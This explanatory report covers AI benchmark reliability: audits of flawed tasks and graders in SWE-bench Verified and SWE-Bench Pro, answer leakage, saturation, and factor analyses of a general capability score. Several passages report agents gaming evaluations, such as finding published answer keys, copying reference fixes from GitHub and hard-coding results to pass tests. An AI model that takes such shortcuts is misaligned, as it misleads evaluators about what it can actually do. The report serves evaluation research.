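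Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With the better search tool, Claude Opus 4 retrieved 50.8% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 retrieved 36.9%, but their accuracy was almost the same (36.1% and 35.4%). BrowseComp seems mainly to test whether an agent can plan a search and persist with it. GPQA and MATH barely test these skills, so a model could improve a lot on either without getting better at BrowseComp.

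### What a correct answer leaves open

A final score doesn't show which step an agent is weak at. Suppose a task has five steps, and success on each is independent of the others. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. An agent that finds the right page 59% of the time and never makes a mistake afterwards gets the same score. A better search tool would help the second agent much more than the first.

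Even a single correct answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that returns "White; 5876" may have completed all six steps, or it may have remembered that White's flight was the shortest in his group and never looked at the photograph. It may also have found the published answer, since the GAIA paper prints this question with its answer on the second page. When Mialon and colleagues typed the questions into a search engine in 2023, the first page of results contained only 7.4% of the Level 1 answers and none of the others. The public questions have now been online for three years, and some agents search for the benchmark itself.

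Evaluators can tell which of these happened only from the trajectory, and GAIA's leaderboard makes the reasoning trace optional. BrowseComp-Plus labels the evidence behind each answer, so evaluators can check whether an agent retrieved and cited those documents. With the better search tool, 83.4% of GPT-5's citations pointed to labeled evidence. But a model could remember an answer and then search for pages to support it, much as o3 did when it helped build the collection.

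## Audits of the tasks, graders and logs

A benchmark score rests on the assumptions that the tasks are solvable, that the grader accepts correct work and rejects wrong work, and that agents did the work they got credit for. Auditors check these assumptions by reading tasks, rerunning graders and searching logs. The most detailed audits cover programming benchmarks, and they have found enough faults to change how those scores should be read.

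### SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had created the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

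The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the issue didn't specify. In one task, for example, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is named in the developers' fix but not in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the issue. For example, the developers of SymPy fixed three faults in one change, but the agent sees a report of only one and has to pass tests for all three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

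OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3, a good model, often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. This choice also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 would have passed them.

Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, failing only 25 tasks, so it must have solved at least 57 of those 82. If nobody could solve them without luck or inside knowledge, any score above about 84% required one or the other. Good guesses probably explain some of the solutions, since an agent that follows a project's conventions will often choose the same name or error message as its developers. Memory is the more worrying explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned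 that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference fix for each task, and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it knew. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the reference fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given little more than a task's ID number. The audit shows that leakage happened, but not how much it affected scores, because OpenAI published examples without a count of affected tasks.

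### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these in the original repositories, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient, and some prompts were incomplete or misleading. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

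The benchmark's developers then repaired it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, so 66% of the original set changed, twice OpenAI's estimate. However, for 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Excluding those, the team repaired or removed 257 tasks, or 35% of the original set, which is close to the OpenAI engineers' figure.

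One repaired task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents used the name of its folder, "Sample.app", as the instructions said, but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues kept the test and added the missing detail to the instructions. To check such repairs, they required an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix to solve the task from the new text alone.

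After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. Newer models account for some of the increase, but the repairs clearly contributed. Instructions were repaired for 27 tasks, including 18 that no agent tested on the old version had solved. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Most of the apparent room for improvement on the old benchmark came from tasks that a good programmer could also have failed.

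Copying, by contrast, had raised scores. One frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is more than the usual gap between leading models.

### Errors in both directions

Expert reviews are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined whether language models could find overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two models from different companies, and flagged the task only if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks with known labels, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

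One flagged task is to stop a date widget in Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The task description doesn't specify what the widget should return instead, but the test requires exactly "0-0-0". The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 88% of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty, so difficulty doesn't explain it.

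Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, or up to 12 percentage points. These gains are probably overestimates, because when the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tests also passed, and many of those were presumably wrong.

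Lenient tests inflate scores by a similar amount. When Dong and colleagues applied SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, it rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent that scores 75% would lose about 13 points. The two kinds of error could therefore nearly cancel out, making the total score about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Researchers who use the verdicts to study which tasks a model can do would be misled more than those who use only the total.

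Strengthened tests can also introduce errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS developers found new tests tied too closely to the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests.

Newer benchmarks have the same problems. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks and confirmed each defect by running an example. In the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even after one block of its changes was removed. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, and rerunning the model on identical input changed the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

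### Science questions

Defect rates vary widely among science benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI auditor on 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in five of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or 2.5%, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 8% for GPQA. For Humanity's Last Exam, it reported major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it examined, or 27%.

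If all those HLE questions were unanswerable, a perfect scientist would score about 73%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored 74.2% with tools. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since an AI auditor makes mistakes and a question with a major problem may still have a findable answer. Still, models may have much less room to improve on HLE than their scores suggest.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Tasks examined | Share with reported defects |
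|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 23% (strict tests only) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | 731 | 35% (strict tests only) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | 731 | 66% repaired or removed |
| DeepSWE | *Veritas* | 106 | 34% (lenient tests) |
| GPQA Diamond | *Automated Benchmark Auditing* | 198 | 2.5% |
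| Humanity's Last Exam | *Automated Benchmark Auditing* | 500 | 27% |

Some defects are hard to spot until a capable agent attempts the task. For instance, a limit on numerical error may look reasonable until a correct program fails because it lists its results in a different order. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of two scientific data-analysis benchmarks. Giving the auditor the agents' programs and results as well as the task files raised the share of known defects it found in ScienceAgentBench from 83.3% to 91.7% for one model. Dan and colleagues also studied agents' failures and found 39 suspect tasks that they had missed when reading the files.

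### What agents did during their runs

A grader that checks only the final answer can give credit for an answer reached the wrong way, even if it judges every answer correctly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench for shortcuts and breakdowns, then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper, instead of solving the task. Other agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. Eight cases are too few to change a leaderboard much, but the hand check covered only flagged transcripts, so it could not show how many cases the search had missed. The hundreds of copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro show that the problem can be far larger when agents can easily get the answers.

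If an agent finds the answer key during a run, the run measures its ability to find the key instead of its ability to solve the task. This matters especially for comparisons between domains, because a model more inclined to look for published answers would score higher on web questions, programming tasks and science questions at once, which would look like a broad improvement in ability.

Failures can be just as misleading. In about 40% of the failed tasks, the agent hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions called for a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted as wrong.

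A scaffold can also leak test examples to the agent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, included real test examples in its prompt. They noticed only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

Reading the logs also revealed differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent scores zero whether it declines to book a flight or books it with the wrong credit card.

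### When the best scores are too close

A benchmark with sound tasks and honest runs may still be unable to rank the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks with a saturation index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of s₁ − s₅. S is close to 1 when this difference is small compared with SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (S of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9).

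The exact count depends on how one estimates the noise. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. Suppose that the top model scores 96% on 400 questions and the fifth scores 93%. Their formula gives

SE = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.93 × 0.07) / √400] = 0.072

so R = 0.03/0.072 = 0.42 and S = 0.84, which is high. Dividing by 400 instead gives an SE of 0.016 and an S of 0.03, which is low. In the paper's own check, this change left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same category, although their order stayed much the same. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, but the ranking from most to least saturated is more dependable.

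The study also found that larger test sets were less saturated, which follows partly from the formula. Benchmarks with private test questions did not seem less saturated, but there were only four of them.

Dong and colleagues argue that much of benchmark saturation comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail, although the usual response is to write harder tasks. Their clearest evidence is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose numerical scores separate the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers instead recorded only whether each run matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten models became indistinguishable. Pass-or-fail grading discarded the margin by which nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human.

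A stricter pass mark doesn't solve this. Requiring agents to match the contest winner separated some of the newest models, but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every contest. The researchers instead propose the score

s = G × min{3, max[0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)]}

where J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong reference result. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a database query takes 8 seconds at first and an expert gets it down to 4. An agent that also reaches 4 seconds scores 1. One that reaches 2 seconds scores log(2/8) / log(4/8) = 2, because it has halved the time twice. The cap of 3 stops one spectacular result from dominating the average.

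Solutions that pass the same task can differ greatly in speed. On one Terminal-Bench task about optimizing a portfolio calculation, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's median solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the original program, compared with 1.3 times for each of the other two.

However, the case for graded credit is strong for optimization problems but weak for most of the mixed set. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had tests that compared a measured quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified did. An answer to a GAIA question, such as "White; 5876", also cannot improve on the reference. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of one another, and separating them would take more tasks and better tests.

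### Scores that hide inconsistency

Repeating easy tasks can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The models answer in a single reply without tools, so it tests models rather than agents.

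The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The researchers' main measure is much stricter. It is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

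Much of this drop comes from requiring all 16 attempts to be right. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, like GPT-6.2 Astra, would get 16 independent attempts right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. Its actual rate was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. The human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured their consistency. The results therefore show that models occasionally get easy questions wrong, but not that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

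Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. At least for this model, reasoning effort affects performance on symbolic problems far more than it affects reading pictures, which some GAIA questions require.

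### Whether a sound score measures the intended ability

Benchmark developers often do not establish what their scores measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, which 29 experts coded. Only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but the experts considered nearly half of those definitions contested. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities.

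These percentages are approximate because a second reading of 46 papers matched the first only moderately well. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But the figure for statistical tests is low enough that moderate errors in classifying the papers would not change the conclusion.

A benchmark can pass every check described above and still support a narrower claim than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so even a perfect score provides little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers. An auditor who checked all 30 problems would find no wrong answers or unfair grading.

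GSM8K has a similar ambiguity because its word problems test both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Audits can show that a score is wrong or too noisy to be useful, but confirming every stored answer in GSM8K would not show which skill had improved when a model's score rose. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model also improved on tests that depend mainly on one of the two skills.

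## Correlations between benchmarks across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as we would expect if the benchmarks measured the same ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are in different categories.

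Epoch's notes on its method give the last two figures in the opposite order and count 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The order given here is almost certainly the intended one, because Epoch describes the correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them. Some individual correlations are also unreliable, because Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in 15.

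Still, the overall pattern is strong, and many other researchers have found it. Its cause is less clear. It could be one general ability, or separate abilities that developers improve at the same time.

### From correlations to components

A correlation matrix is a table with a row and a column for each benchmark, and each cell holds the correlation between two of them. Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, too many to interpret one by one, so researchers summarize the matrix with principal component analysis.

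The method first rescales each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. It then finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, requiring the squared weights to add up to 1 because larger weights would otherwise always give more variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12, so a component with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half of the total variance.

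Suppose that k benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another. The first component then weights them equally, at 1/√k each. The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k from the benchmarks themselves plus k(k − 1)r from the pairs, and the weights divide this by k:

first eigenvalue = [k + k(k − 1)r] / k = 1 + (k − 1)r

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The study covers 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, and twelve benchmarks. These include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and two versions of Terminal-Bench, as well as tests of customer service and professional work. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from those. Their average rank correlation was 0.79, so the formula gives

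1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

which is 81% of 12. Zhu observed an eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4%. The two don't match exactly, partly because Zhu calculated the eigenvalue from Pearson correlations instead of rank correlations.

The percentage therefore adds little to the average correlation. If twelve benchmarks correlate at about 0.79 on average, the first component will account for about four-fifths of the variance. A headline such as "one dimension explains 79% of AI performance" means only that models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and is not a discovery about how models work.

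### How many factors to keep

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the correlations come from. With one factor, the model is

z = λg + e

where z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark, g is its level on the general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly the factor affects it) and e is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. Two benchmarks then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If a science test has a loading of 0.9 and a coding test has one of 0.8, they should correlate at 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the science scores, and the other 19% belongs to that test alone.

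Principal component analysis mixes the variance specific to each benchmark with the variance that benchmarks share, while factor analysis separates the two. Percentages from the two methods are easy to confuse, because a component's percentage is usually a share of the total variance, while a factor's is often a share of only the common variance.

Random data also produce factors, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Parallel analysis generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In Zhu's data, the first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, and the second's was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps one factor.

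However, this test makes a second factor very hard to detect. The eigenvalues add up to 12, so the first leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed 64% of that to pass. It had 37%, about four times an equal share among the eleven. In random data of this size, the largest eigenvalue rarely reaches twice the average. The scores could easily contain a second dimension that fails the test only because the first is so strong.

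Other studies differ in how many factors they keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. This only weakly confirms Zhu's result, because the scores come from the same leaderboard. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that accounts for almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), two dimensions were enough to approximate the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks.

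Kearns (2025) kept five factors in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which used scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The large sample of models probably helped, since random eigenvalues get closer to 1 as the sample grows, which lets smaller factors exceed them. The tasks were also less alike. Two that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and one about chains of liars correlated at only 0.11.

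The count also depends on which abilities the tests cover. Haznitrama and colleagues built a set of puzzles from three tests that psychologists use on people, and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, but one part, visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to establish that visual reasoning is a separate ability, but a factor analysis of text benchmarks could not have detected such an ability.

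### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general factor into a number for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the statistics of school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

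Epoch estimates all these numbers together using only the scores, not release dates or computing power. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to fix the scale. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so the expected scores are

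WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's capability score from 140 to 150 adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, even though the formula gives each model only one capability score. So a much larger gain on one benchmark than on another is not by itself evidence that a new model improved more at one skill. The first benchmark may have a steeper slope, or the second may be close to its ceiling.

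Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. It still fits the scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But several abilities that rose together would also produce a good fit.

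Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse in other domains. The method puts every domain on a scale that rises at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

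Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores. That is a small gap, as a point in the middle of the scale corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. These results suggest that one company's priorities can raise software scores more than mathematics scores for years, even when both are rising.

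### Release date and model size

New models are better than old ones at almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks whose scores span several years. Epoch's example is METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way. A benchmark that only includes models from the past year has fewer comparisons between models of such different ability, so its correlations with other benchmarks tend to be lower.

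To see how much this could matter, suppose that two benchmarks correlate with each other at r and that each correlates with release date at a. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of date is

(r − a²) / (1 − a²)

If r is 0.79 and a is 0.7, the partial correlation controlling for date is (0.79 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.59. If date were the only thing connecting the two benchmarks, r would be 0.7² = 0.49 and the partial correlation would be zero. Date therefore explains a lot of the agreement in this example, but not all of it.

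Zhu's results are similar. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

This fall of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. It also missed the threshold of 15 points that Zhu had set before the analysis. The fall was 24.1 points when the data had one row for each base model instead of one for each reasoning setting. The 74.5% comes from a solution with three factors, a number that none of the usual rules selects. Zhu needed more than one factor because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment.

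Removing the effect of date can also remove too much. Newer models have better data and training methods, and if these raise a general ability, the adjustment removes part of the ability it is supposed to isolate. The adjusted correlations show how much the benchmarks agree among models of similar age, but not how much of the trend came from general improvement and how much from separate work on each domain.

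Kearns studied model size in the same way. The average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a proxy for size and proposes a statistical model that separates the two. This statistical model also passes scores through an S-shaped curve like Epoch's, and its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

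However, Kearns also tried the curve without the adjustment for size, and the three factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve must therefore have been mostly responsible for breaking up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%. The size of the general factor evidently depends on technical choices about how to scale the scores, and no choice is obviously correct.

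### Whether one number is enough for prediction

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on a new benchmark better than one average does. The targets were four benchmarks that resemble paid work: GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench 2.1; and two tests of customer service, one in banking. Zhu hid each target in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using some models to fit the prediction and the rest to test it.

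A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77.1% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 5.5. Prediction improved for three of the four benchmarks individually, but the interval for one of the customer-service tests included zero.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. With two methods based on decision trees, the result reversed, and using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The 96 configurations are probably too few for tree methods, which were also somewhat less accurate than ridge regression when predicting from the plain average. The linear result is therefore more believable, but the gain from using three factors is small.

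Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. So the average leaves out some information about models, but this isn't unique to the work-like benchmarks. Zhu had planned to call the work-like benchmarks a separate factor only if parallel analysis kept a factor for them, and it didn't.

The three factors themselves are suggestive. After the adjustment for date, the strongest loadings were:

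| Factor | Benchmarks with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (1.01), GDPval (0.84), Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond (0.95), instruction following (0.86), long documents (0.67) |
| 3 | CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems (0.99), Humanity's Last Exam (0.49) |

Zhu labels the first factor agentic, the second academic knowledge, and the third physics and hard reasoning. The labels fit loosely, since AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers, loads at 0.69 on the agentic factor. The factors also overlap heavily, with the third correlating at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second. But if this grouping holds up in new data, the graduate science questions in GPQA and the research physics in CritPt would be less closely related than their shared subject suggests, and a developer could not assume that progress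 on GPQA would carry over to CritPt.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising it. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, each needing separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on them all.

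Both have precedents. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialized systems at many language tasks.

Epoch looked for clues in the second component of the scores behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, but it had a recognizable pattern:

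| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | physical reasoning about images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding videos | −0.35 |

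A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at advanced mathematics and vision, than expected from its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

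The evidence is also weak for statistical reasons. Most models had no scores on most of the benchmarks, and Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This could exaggerate existing patterns, including differences between companies. The component also combines mathematics with vision, so it doesn't cleanly separate acting from reasoning. Claude's weakness in mathematics relative to the average doesn't rule out some transfer from programming. Training on programming may have improved Claude's mathematics, but less than direct work on mathematics improved other companies' models.

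Epoch considers developers' spending on specialized training data stronger evidence for the contingent world. If work on one domain improved all the others, developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry. But this evidence isn't conclusive either, since a company might buy data to gain the last few percentage points in a valuable domain even if most of its progress came from general improvement.

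A new benchmark of a skill nobody had trained models for would be a better test. In the deep world, scores on it should follow the general factor from the start. Epoch points out that it is hard to know which skills qualify, because developers don't disclose everything their models have seen in training. Published benchmarks may also give a misleading picture of how often general ability fails to carry over, because those on which the top models do badly attract attention.

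### Krakauer's objection and a version with four abilities

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they still disagree about why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the AI version of this debate confuses a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of scores, with a cause, a single capacity that makes the scores rise together. Finding the first component does not establish that such a capacity exists.

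Krakauer cites the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. For example, models might vary equally in each of 100 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark score might be the sum of a random 80 of them. Two benchmarks would then share about 64 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. This is close to the average correlation in Zhu's data, although no skill in the example is more general than another. Improving one skill would raise scores slightly on most benchmarks and not at all on the others.

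Krakauer's own data include much of the usual mix of benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models, and still accounted for 77% after the time trend was removed. This is evidence for a strong statistical factor even among models of similar age, at least for questions answered in a single reply and short programs.

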